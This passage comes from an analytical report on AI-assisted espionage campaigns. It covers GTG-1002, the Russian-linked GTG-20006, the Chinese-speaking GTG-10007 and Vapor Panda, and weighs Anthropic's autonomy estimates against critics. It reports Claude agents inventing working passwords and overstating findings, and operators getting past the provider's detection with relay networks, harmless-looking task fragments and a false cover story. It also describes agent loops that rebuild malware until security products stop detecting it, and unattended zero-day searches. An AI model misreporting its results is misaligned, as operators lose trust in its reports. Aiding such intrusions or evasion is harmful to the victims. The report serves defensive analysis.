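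Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. Anthropic reports that the agents claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators had to spend more time validating the agents' claims, which limited the operation's overall effectiveness. Neither he nor the November report gives a figure for the false claims or the hours spent checking them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained about the missing figures in comments quoted by CyberScoop. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the fabrications were a nuisance or the reason many attempts failed.

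Some of these errors ought to be easier to catch than others. For example, a simple program can test whether a password works, without relying on the model's judgment. Anthropic reports that the agents systematically tried credentials and worked out what each one opened, but also that they claimed access they did not have. Presumably they sometimes skipped a test, misread its result or reported success anyway. A framework that recorded the server's response, instead of Claude's description of it, would have prevented some of these false claims.

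Mistaking public information for a secret is harder to fix, because a checker needs to know what the victim has already published and what the sponsor wants to learn. An intelligence analyst may know this, but an agent that sees one fragment of an operation and has been given a false story about its purpose would struggle to judge.

False claims could also do more damage when agents work from saved notes. If one session records an invented password as real, the next may waste hours on it or plan a route through the network that depends on it. Anthropic does not report that this happened, but the design allowed it, and the human reviews were probably the main protection. Anthropic called the fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that judgment was about the Claude models available in September 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

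### An ordinary set of techniques

In June 2026 Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, spread over 13 of the 14 tactics. The median attacker used 16 techniques, but 30 was not exceptional. Dozens of attackers whom Anthropic considered a medium risk had similar profiles, and several low-risk ones used more than 30.

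The number of tactics is just as uninformative. GTG-1002 used Claude in 13, and the operator who attacked Vietnamese infrastructure used it in 12, but mostly as an assistant. GTG-1002's agents ran the commands themselves, and its framework connected the stages into a single operation.

Guru and colleagues concluded that this orchestration set the group apart. They gave it the maximum risk score of 100, the highest of any attacker they had studied. Anthropic designed the scoring and based it partly on its own view of the attacker and of how much the model had contributed, so the score summarizes the company's judgment and is not separate evidence for it. The comparison of techniques is more persuasive because it shows that a standard checklist would have missed what was new about the campaign.

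MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, had no category for an AI agent that links actions together and decides on the next one. Its entry on the campaign lists familiar actions such as scanning, exploitation, the use of stolen accounts and data collection. One item covers obtaining access to an AI tool, but nearly all the others could describe a team of human hackers using the same software.

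### Detection and shutdown

Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one of the company's automated systems for spotting suspicious use raised an alert, and that human investigators then took over. According to the November report, the activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained.

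Congressman Seth Magaziner asked why this had taken two weeks. Graham pointed to the relay network, which made the traffic hard to trace, and to the division of the attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. The operators' cover story had also deceived the model. Magaziner thought any request to look for weaknesses in a network should raise an immediate flag. But companies ask Claude to find weaknesses in their own networks in order to fix them, and flagging every such request would mostly catch defenders.

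The investigation lasted another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, worked out how far the campaign had gone, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the logs. Because detection had already taken two weeks, some of the group's accounts could have remained active for more than three weeks after the first attack. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts or when it banned the last one.

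Afterwards Anthropic improved the classifiers that look for malicious hacking and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also shared technical traces of the campaign with partners, including other AI developers. Klein told CyberScoop that the company did not want to release these traces to the public. Security firms outside the sharing agreements therefore could not search their customers' networks for signs of the group, or check Anthropic's account against what they found.

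The bans cut the group off from the Claude agents that had done most of the hands-on work. The control software, the tool servers and the campaign memory were presumably on machines the operators controlled, so the bans would not have removed them. Because MCP is an open standard, the group could have tried to connect another model to the same tools. Anthropic's November report mentions no such attempt, but the company could not have seen one. Any access the group had already passed to other teams would also have lasted until the victims changed the stolen passwords and removed the back doors.

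## How well the 80 to 90 percent figure holds up

Anthropic has described the 80 to 90 percent figure in several ways. In the full report, it estimates that Claude did that share of "all tactical work". In its announcement, it left out the word "tactical" and applied the figure to the whole campaign. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken remarks, to work that had previously required humans.

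A campaign includes choosing the victims and using the stolen documents, which tactical work does not, so a reader could accept the full report's claim about tactical work and reject the announcement's claim about the campaign. Anthropic doesn't define what it counted or show how it reached the number in any of these versions.

### What Anthropic inferred it from

The full report bases the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and "activity patterns". The tempo is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, since software must have been sending several requests per second. But a percentage can't be calculated from the speed, because the agents could have worked just as fast if humans had done a third of the job between bursts. The speed also doesn't show which decisions Claude made and which came from an ordinary script, because a script can send a model thousands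 of prepared requests.

Anthropic also reports that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and says this confirms that the model was analysing stolen files and not writing explanations for a person to read. The imbalance is consistent with that, but any agent takes in much more than it writes, even under close supervision, because the scaffolding keeps returning results to it. Anthropic does not describe the activity patterns in any detail, though it had the logs and could have published a simple count, such as how many commands the agents ran for each human message.

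Anthropic corrected the request rate, cutting the peak speed roughly a thousandfold. This does not undermine the argument based on speed, because the corrected rate is still far beyond what a human operator could manage. Anthropic left the 80 to 90 percent figure unchanged, which suggests that the estimate never depended closely on the speed.

### The arithmetic

The two worked examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check of the figure. In the break-in example, the agents worked for 60 to 240 minutes and the human for 2 to 10, so the human's share of the total time could have been anywhere from 0.8 percent (2 of 242 minutes) to 14 percent (10 of 70). In the database example, the agents worked for 120 to 360 minutes and the human for 5 to 20, which gives a range of 1.4 percent (5 of 365 minutes) to 14 percent (20 of 140).

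These extremes pair a short human review with a long agent run, or a long review with a short run. If the long reviews went with the long runs, the human share of the time was between 3 and 5 percent in both examples. Measured by time, humans probably did much less than the "10 to 20 percent of total effort" that Anthropic attributes to them.

Counting steps gives a different answer. In the break-in example, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the human, a human share of 12.5 percent. In the database example, it lists nine and two, a human share of 18 percent. Both fall within the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic's figure implies, but this may be a coincidence, since the result depends on how finely the work is divided. Anthropic groups the 14 actions under five headings, and counting each heading as one step raises the human share to 29 percent.

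| What is counted | Human share |
|---|---|
| Time, break-in example | 0.8 to 14 percent; 3 to 4 percent if long reviews went with long runs |
| Time, database example | 1.4 to 14 percent; 4 to 5 percent if long reviews went with long runs |
| Listed actions, break-in example | 12.5 percent |
| Listed actions, database example | 18 percent |
| Requests, assuming 1,000 for one target and six human decisions | 0.6 percent |
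| Labour replaced, taking Graham's ten-person team and one manager | 9 percent |

None of these measures includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. According to CyberScoop, that work involved scripting, setting up servers and a good deal of backend development. Anthropic has not said how long it took. If, for illustration, two engineers spent a month on it (about 320 hours), that would add nearly 11 hours of human work for each of the 30 targets, more than the agents' longest times in both examples combined. Humans would then have put in just over half the total hours. If the group had attacked 300 targets with the same framework, the human share would have fallen to about 14 percent. The 80 to 90 percent figure could therefore be roughly right for each additional target but far too high for the whole project.

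The figure also includes work that led nowhere. If an agent spends six hours on a flaw that an experienced hacker would have dismissed in a minute, the AI's share of the work rises by any measure in the table. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and Anthropic does not separate useful work from wasted work.

The human share of the work, measured by time, may also be too low. Anthropic writes that Claude's false claims required "careful validation of all claimed results". That is hard to do in such short reviews, so the operators may have done much of the checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not time it.

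Even an accurate measure of how people and agents divided the time would be weak evidence of who controlled the operation. A judge may need only five minutes to sign a search warrant that took detectives a week to prepare, but the detectives can't enter the house without it. Similarly, if the operators had walked away, the attack would have stopped at the next approval gate, however much work the agents had already done. But the operators had put the gates there, so this doesn't prove that the agents would have failed without human approval. The agents' 90 percent share of the work therefore doesn't measure how close they were to working without people.

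### The critics and the replies

#### Missing evidence

The most common complaint in November 2025 was that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to search their networks for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained no actionable intelligence, according to CyberScoop. A specialist who goes by djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report. Anthropic had not named the tools or explained how a defender would recognise an AI agent in a network. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the report with the detailed indicators of Chinese espionage that CISA and foreign agencies had recently published.

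Anthropic answered that it had shared its indicators privately. Other companies have been more open. The Stack points to the security firm Volexity, which in October 2025 published indicators for a hacking group believed to have links to China, along with its reasons for thinking the group used language models. Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, but conceded that no single clue could prove that the group had used a model.

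Indicators of compromise would not have been enough to check the 80 to 90 percent figure anyway. Outsiders could have used them to confirm that GTG-1002 had been in a particular network, but not to tell whether Claude or a person had chosen each step. For that, they would need the session logs or detailed counts drawn from those logs. Easterly's list of missing facts was more relevant, because it included how often humans had to intervene and which tasks standard tools could have done without AI.

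#### Ordinary tools

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic does not dispute that the tools were off-the-shelf, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Tim Mitchell of the security firm Sophos argued in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that the agent had replaced the person who would normally operate the tools, so defenders had nothing new to defend against but much less time to notice an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, also called the attacks trivial in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, but he was worried that an AI had largely orchestrated them.

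Mitchell and Wilkes answer the charge that nothing was new, but ordinary tools still complicate the percentage. When Claude starts a network scanner, the scanner may test thousands of addresses using methods its programmers wrote years ago. Anthropic divides the work between humans and AI, with no share for ordinary software, so it presumably credits the scanner's work to Claude. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. To the extent that she is right, hackers had already automated some of the 80 to 90 percent before language models existed. Anthropic gives no separate figure for Claude's own contribution, which was to choose what to run, interpret the results, write code where needed and decide what to try next.

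#### Could the agents have done it?

The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work done by AI, not its success rate. An agent can do most of the work and still fail most of the time. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, misread the figure when he asked, according to TechRadar, why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Anthropic reported that the attackers did have trouble with hallucinations. Other critics pointed to the small number of successful break-ins, which is a good argument against alarm but doesn't show that the percentage is wrong.

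Mitrokotsa's better reason for doubt was that linking the phases of a complex attack without human validation is difficult, and that people had to correct Claude's invented credentials. She saw a hybrid operation, in which the AI mapped networks, looked for flaws, generated exploits and collected credentials while humans supervised the critical decisions. This is very close to what Anthropic described, and much of the disagreement is about whether to call such an operation "autonomous". Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated, and told Live Science that the hallucinations and the low success rate were among the details that seemed credible.

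Research from the same year supports the claim that AI agents could do much of the hands-on work, though it doesn't show how much Claude did for GTG-1002. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Michael Coates, a security investor, told the House Committee on Homeland Security about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. However, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, still requires a lot of human intervention and expertise.

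#### Anthropic's interest in the story

Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise. Rachyl Jones argued in Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* that the story advertised Anthropic's lead, because the hackers had chosen Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The Stack, which reported LeCun's remarks, also recalled a 2024 claim by Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities. In the published example, the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

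Anthropic had an interest in the story, and its record is a good reason to ask for evidence. But the company also disclosed that a simple cover story had fooled Claude, that the model had invented results, and that detection took up to two weeks, all of which a pure advertisement would have left out. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open-weight models of its own. Graham asked Congress for government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, help for defenders and continued controls on chip exports, but not for limits on open-weight models. However, he argued that Anthropic could catch the group only because the group had used an American company's system, and an opponent of open-weight models could easily use that argument.

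### What rests on Anthropic's word

Graham testified under oath, which made a false statement riskier, but he only restated the company's estimate. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had taken its account of the campaign from Anthropic's report when it invited the company to testify, so the hearing adds little independent support. The headline of the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "partially autonomous", which is more cautious than Graham's "largely autonomous". MITRE ATT&CK also lists the campaign, but it classifies reported behaviour and does not independently measure how much of it an AI carried out.

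China's denial does not help assess the percentage either. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Lin rejected the attribution in general terms and said China fights hacking according to law, but he did not address what Claude had done.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* calls the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This is weaker than the "high confidence" Anthropic expressed in 2025, though it may just be looser wording. The report also finds that other attackers have since adopted the same way of working, which makes the original account more believable, but this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

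Anthropic is the only public source for the number of targets and successful break-ins, the length of the human reviews, Claude's false claims, and the division of work between Claude and its operators. The request rate and the outside research make it likely that agents carried out most of the hands-on steps between human approvals. The 80 to 90 percent figure is best treated as a judgment by investigators who had read the logs, not as a measurement, because Anthropic published neither a definition of what the figure covers nor a count to support it.

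## Russian-linked and Chinese-speaking operations of 2026 with unattended tasks

While the operators of GTG-1002 were away, their agents could work only until the next step that needed human approval. In September 2026 Anthropic described two later espionage operations in which some tasks ran on a schedule or in a loop without anyone present to approve each step. In the first, which the company links to Russian intelligence, agents rebuilt the group's malware when security products detected it, and scheduled jobs maintained access to stolen accounts. In the second, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used agents to search for software flaws around the clock and collect documents on a schedule.

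Both groups used Claude, but Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, so the cases are poor evidence of what those models could do. The cases may also be unusual, because Anthropic picked them as the most notable and novel activity it found between December 2025 and August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

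### GTG-20006 and what it stole

Anthropic calls the Russian-linked group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. (Forest Blizzard, the group that used PROMPTSTEAL, belongs to Russian military intelligence.) Anthropic considers the methods and targets of one operator, a Russian speaker who goes by "JackPoterz", typical of Russian state espionage. In January 2025 Google had wondered whether Russian groups were avoiding Western AI platforms to escape monitoring, but this group relied heavily on one.

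Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations targeted by the group, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, intelligence and defence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. The count covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks, so these organisations were not necessarily all breached. It is also rough, since Anthropic separately reports that the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

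The group got into many of its targets. It stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. It took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, with at least two former senior Ukrainian officials among the targets. Flaws in video surveillance services let it watch victims' live camera feeds. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

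The group took a recurring interest in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered its design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. Martin reports that the group used Claude for this analysis. Anthropic's wording doesn't confirm this, but Anthropic would have had little chance to see the work if the group had done it without Claude.

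In GTG-1002 the agents had sorted stolen data by its likely value, and what the sponsor did with it could not be seen. Here the agents seem to have gone further and turned a stolen file into an account of how a weapon component works and who supplies its parts, though someone still had to want that account and use it.

### The malware-rebuilding loop

Security companies collect malware samples and write signatures, which are descriptions of a file or its behaviour that their products look for. The simplest signature is a hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Once a signature is in use, the hackers have to change the malware or write something new. This takes skilled work, and defenders have long relied on forcing attackers to do it.

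GTG-20006 had some agents monitor whether security products were detecting its malware. If they found a detection, agents identified the part responsible, modified it and rebuilt the program, repeating this until the products no longer detected it. The new version then went onto disposable servers for victims' devices to download. If a product later detected that version, the process could start again.

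This job suits an agent because the result is easy to check. GTG-1002's operators could not trust Claude when it reported that a password worked. In the rebuilding loop, the verdict came from a security product, not from the model. But that verdict covers only whether the malware was detected. A rebuilt program might escape notice because it no longer does anything, and Anthropic does not say whether the agents tested for that. A product that misses a file during a test may still stop it on a victim's computer because of how the file behaves there.

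Anthropic is not entirely clear about how much of the cycle ran without a person. In its summary of trends, it writes that the workflow rebuilt and redeployed the tools automatically. In the case study, it writes that the agents "were designed to" keep going until nothing detected the malware, which describes what the operators intended. Later it writes that "the actor" used Claude to modify and redeploy whatever had been flagged. The most natural reading is that agents did the repeated testing and rebuilding by themselves, while a human may sometimes have helped deploy the new version.

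Anthropic also does not say how long the loop ran or how many versions it produced, and its text does not contain the 130-day figure that has circulated. Microsoft (2026) dates the group's AI-supported operations from February and describes the intrusions as still going on at the end of July. The whole operation therefore lasted at least five months, but this does not establish how long the loop ran, since it may have started late or run in bursts.

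The best outside evidence on the pace of rebuilding comes from the security firm ReversingLabs. Within 25 days, it received five builds of a stager (a small program that fetches the main malware), each with a different hash. A similarity comparison grouped them into just two variants of the code, so most of the builds probably differed only slightly. ReversingLabs would expect this pattern from the loop Anthropic described, but acknowledges that its data cannot show whether AI produced the builds.

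Five builds in 25 days is one every five or six days, which a human programmer could manage. The group may have made others that never reached ReversingLabs, so the true rate could be much higher. The rebuilding evidently did not hide the malware from everyone, since ReversingLabs identified and classified it weeks before Anthropic published. The firm credits this to looking at behaviour and past samples, a kind of analysis it sells.

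Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, and that attackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. It rightly qualifies the second claim with "at least in theory", because nobody has published the figures needed to show that this has happened. Those figures would compare how long attackers took to produce an undetected build after a new signature with how long defenders took to catch that build.

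### Scheduled renewal of stolen access

When someone signs in to a cloud service such as Microsoft 365, the service issues an access token, a digital pass that lets them keep working without retyping their password. The token expires after a while, but the user's software can renew it. GTG-20006 tricked people into approving sign-ins that the hackers had started, so the service gave the hackers tokens for the victims' accounts.

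Scheduled jobs then renewed the stolen tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage, both without human involvement, according to Anthropic. The group also automated registering its own devices with the victims' organisations, which gave it another way to keep its access.

State hacking groups are known for maintaining access for months. The evidence on GTG-1002 did not show this, and its operators seem to have passed their access to other teams. In GTG-20006, software did at least part of this work by renewing tokens. But a short script on a timer can renew tokens without any AI, and Anthropic does not say whether a model took part in each renewal or only helped write the script. If a script did the renewals, the case shows that AI made the operation easier to build, but not that an agent was maintaining access to the accounts.

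The arrangement was also fragile. If an organisation cancelled the tokens and removed the unfamiliar devices, the scheduled job would have nothing left to renew, and the group would have to phish someone else there.

### What the Russian-linked operators did themselves

Phishing was heavily automated too. AI-driven workflows found and registered suitable domain names, set up the hosting, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Registering domains and setting up hosting are part of the second of the seven jobs, obtaining infrastructure, which people had handled in the cases up to August 2025. Anthropic does not say who opened the accounts or paid for the domains and servers.

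According to Anthropic, the human stepped in mainly to edit the *skills* that drove the workflows. A skill is a saved set of instructions that Claude Code consults for a particular kind of task. If phishing emails were failing, for example, an operator could rewrite the skill once and every later run would follow the new version. Such edits may take little time, but without them a workflow that had stopped producing results would have kept failing.

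Humans also made each targeting decision and directed the agents that ran commands inside victims' networks. Anthropic therefore places the case in the middle of its range of autonomy, below several criminal operations in the same report. The scheduled jobs are at the most autonomous end of that range. Because one campaign can include both tasks that a person directs closely and tasks that nobody watches, a single label such as "autonomous" does not fit the whole campaign.

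### Microsoft's evidence from hotel networks

Unlike with GTG-1002, another company had already found traces of this operation. In July 2026 Microsoft described a campaign it calls CaptiveCrunch, in which hackers interfered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and other venues around the world. People who connected might see a fake browser update containing malware, or a page meant to give the hackers access to their Microsoft account. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) mentions sightings in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia.

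Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. It cites, among other reasons, similarities to an earlier Midnight Blizzard team's phishing, the way the hackers extracted email, and the choice of victims. Microsoft words its attribution more firmly than Anthropic does. Anthropic says the hotel technique in its own case is the one Microsoft had described.

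Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts are consistent. Microsoft did not yet know how the hackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but it suspected a breach of shared suppliers because the affected venues used similar equipment and management systems. Anthropic then reported that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels. Both companies describe malware that stops a victim's antivirus from receiving new signatures. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc among the group's malware, and this is probably the same tool that Microsoft found posing as a "Cloud Sync Service".

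Microsoft provides less evidence of what the AI did. It observed the hackers using AI for "a significant portion" of the operations but did not say how it knew or how large the portion was. It thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement may rest partly on Anthropic's logs. It did not say whether the group had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft could establish from its own data that the malware, the servers and the hijacked networks existed, and it published file hashes and server addresses. Anthropic also published such indicators in September, after keeping those from the 2025 case private.

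Two of Microsoft's findings are relevant to the rebuilding loop. The hackers revised their main Windows malware rapidly, and a second program, which stole passwords and tokens, contained thorough code comments that named particular Microsoft detection signatures and explained how the program avoided them. Microsoft thought the style might indicate AI-generated code. We would expect comments like these if an agent had received a list of detections and rewritten the program in response, although a careful human could also have written them.

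Other findings suggest that people did some of the work. The hackers managed infected computers through a web control panel that supported separate accounts for several operators and showed victims on a map. An operator could browse a victim's files, take a screenshot or turn on a microphone. The panel also had a step-by-step form for building a new version of the malware. The form would be unnecessary if agents did all the rebuilding, so the operators presumably expected to build some versions themselves.

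Some of the campaign's resilience came from ordinary programming. The Windows malware continuously checked whether defenders had removed any of its footholds and restored the missing ones. The control panel could send infected computers a new list of servers if the old ones became unusable. An AI may have helped write these features, but they ran without one, as did the program on JDY's hijacked routers.

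### GTG-10007 and its parallel workstreams

The Chinese-speaking group, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, probably worked from Changsha in Hunan province. Two of its operators were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the two students ran the group's search for software flaws, but Anthropic describes a team and does not say which members did what.

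The group targeted about fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government. Anthropic reports that the group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems and showed that it could alter them, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

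GTG-10007 divided its work into parallel streams that shared tools and servers. One carried out intrusions, another scouted foreign governments' networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, a third looked for flaws in security products, a fourth developed malware, and a fifth collected documents. Within a stream, a lead agent often directed many subagents at once, as in GTG-1002.

The group also kept campaign memory, including its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so members didn't have to remember what the agents had found days earlier. This would have been particularly useful for a team of students and others who presumably had classes or jobs.

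#### The search for flaws

Anthropic compares the group's vulnerability research to a foundry. An agent examined the software of a security product or network device for possible weaknesses. It used published examples and stored notes from earlier work to form a hypothesis about a flaw. It then wrote code to exploit the suspected flaw, tested the code on a copy of the product in the group's own lab, and revised it until it worked. Successful exploits went into a private collection.

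Like the Russian-linked group's rebuilding loop, this process had a test that did not depend on the model's judgment, because an exploit either worked on the lab copy or failed. The operators also told their agents to provide evidence for each finding, which suggests they knew about the false claims that had caused problems for GTG-1002.

One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, meaning flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. Anthropic does not say how many turned out to be real, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders. It also had working exploits for several families of network and security devices. In a separate workflow, it tried to exploit the same kinds of device at government organisations around the world. Anthropic does not report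 that any of those attempts succeeded.

#### Scanning and collection

A second continuous workflow scanned for exposed systems. The operators set its starting scope based on the sectors that interested them. It identified which machines faced the internet, compared them with known flaws and saved the results, which enlarged the list of potential targets for the next round. The agents therefore added to this list themselves, but only by following leads from the scope the operators had chosen. The scans covered several foreign government and diplomatic agencies and more than a dozen Chinese companies.

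The clearest unattended task was collecting material from chosen websites, including public pages of the US military and government, contract notices and social media profiles. A scheduled job ran thirteen agents to do this. Another program summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report, then sent digests to a portal. Anthropic states that no human was in the loop.

The agents got round measures that websites use to block automated visitors, but the documents were public, so they didn't have to break into anything. A failed download would also do the operators little harm. The collection fleet is therefore good evidence that agents can do routine work on a schedule, but not that they could run an intrusion unsupervised.

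### Whether GTG-10007 worked for the state

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but does not name an agency that ordered it, paid for it or received its results. It also does not connect the group's servers or tools to a known state group. The case for a state link rests mostly on the information the operators sought. They scouted foreign governments and gathered military doctrine, defence news and policy papers, which Anthropic describes as matching "state intelligence priorities".

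The group's work may match a government's priorities without that government having ordered it. Students hoping for a career in offensive hacking might build such a system to impress an employer or to sell exploits and reports to any buyer. One operator's job interviews suggest that this person did not have a permanent post in an intelligence service. A contractor could also have hired the team without telling its members who the final customer was. Anthropic warns that technical sophistication no longer indicates who is behind an operation, so the quality of the group's work does not show whether a state directed it.

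The most useful missing fact is who read the digests on the portal. If officials read them, the tie to the state would be fairly strong, but if only the people who built the portal did, the whole collection effort might have been a demonstration.

The automated workflows looked for targets worldwide, but Anthropic reports that the operators concentrated their hands-on work "exclusively" on victims inside China. This is hard to reconcile with the records taken from the Southeast Asian agency, and Anthropic does not explain the apparent conflict. An automated workflow may have obtained those records by querying an exposed system, without anyone working inside the network, or "exclusively" may be too strong.

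It gives no reason for the concentration on China either. The simplest explanation is that the group may have found openings mainly at the Chinese companies it was scanning. Hands-on work began when an automated workflow had produced an opening, or when the group had found a weak password or an exposed control page. The operators may also have preferred systems in their own language, or been willing to scan a foreign ministry but not to enter one without approval. No published evidence favors one of these explanations over the others.

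An intelligence service that spies abroad would not normally need to break into a retailer in its own country. The Chinese victims are easier to explain if the operators were practising or were also hacking for their own purposes. These victims don't rule out a state sponsor, since people who work for a government can also hack on the side.

Anthropic is the only source for the description of the agents' work in GTG-10007, the identification of the students and the list of victims. There is no equivalent of Microsoft's report, and the news coverage, including The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026), summarises Anthropic's findings without adding separate evidence.

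### What continued while the owners were away

The table compares the tasks in the two operations. "Not reported" means Anthropic does not describe the task, though it may still have taken place.

| Task | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A human, for each target | Humans set the starting scope; a scanning loop enlarged it |
| Collecting public information | AI built target lists; unclear whether unattended | Thirteen agents on a schedule |
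| Searching for unknown flaws | Found flaws in camera services; no continuous search reported | Continued without the owners |
| Rebuilding detected malware | Agents in a loop; unclear who released each new version | Not reported |
| Renewing stolen access | Scheduled, no human | Not reported |
| Copying victims' cloud files | Scheduled, no human | Not reported as unattended |
| Moving through a victim's network | Agents under human direction | Agents, with an operator engaged |
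| Improving the workflows | Human | Human |
| Replacing banned accounts | Not reported | Not reported |

If the Russian-linked operators had gone away for a week, the tokens they had stolen would have stayed valid, files would have kept arriving from the victims' cloud storage, and agents could have kept rebuilding the malware. But nobody would have picked new targets or directed the agents deeper into a network. If the Chinese-speaking operators had gone away for a week, they would have come back to new digests, a longer list of exposed systems and perhaps some new exploits. Any opening into a company's network would probably have gone unused until they returned.

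Most of the tasks that continued unattended were repetitive and had results that software could check, such as whether a token was valid or whether an exploit worked on the lab copy. Moving through an unfamiliar network offers fewer such checks, and a mistake there can reveal the whole operation.

Risk does not explain everything, however. Copying files from a victim's cloud storage can also alert the victim, yet GTG-20006 let the copying run on a timer. In GTG-1002, the 2025 campaign, a human had approved what to exfiltrate. GTG-20006's operators gave up that check and presumably accepted the risk once, when they set up the job, although they may have reviewed the files afterwards.

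The unattended tasks also differed in difficulty. Renewing a token repeats the same step. Rebuilding malware requires a new decision whenever a detection gives an unexpected result, and finding an unknown flaw requires many such decisions in a row, with most leads failing. Of the tasks in the table, the flaw search is the strongest evidence that agents can continue difficult work alone. Anthropic does not say how long the search ran without anyone checking on it, which could have been one night or several weeks.

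The same difference would have mattered when Anthropic banned the accounts. A token-renewal script on the operators' own server could have kept running, since it might not have needed Claude. The rebuilding loop and the flaw search would have stopped until somebody connected another model. A hacktivist and several criminals in the same report ran their agents on model access stolen from other customers, but Anthropic does not describe the Russian-linked or Chinese-speaking group doing this, or any of their agents getting a new account on its own.

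## Vapor Panda's October 2026 campaign with the ARTEX attack tool

The espionage agents that Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026 ran on Claude, so the company could stop them, at least for a while, by closing accounts. On 29 October 2026 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported a campaign that no model provider could stop so easily. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese group that combined ARTEX, an attack framework anyone could download, with a commercial model and DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models.

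CrowdStrike first identified the group it calls Vapor Panda in February 2021. The group overlaps with what the security firm Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Vapor Panda had mostly spied on governments, think tanks and energy companies, and CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI-driven tools before. In the 11 days from 17 October, it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

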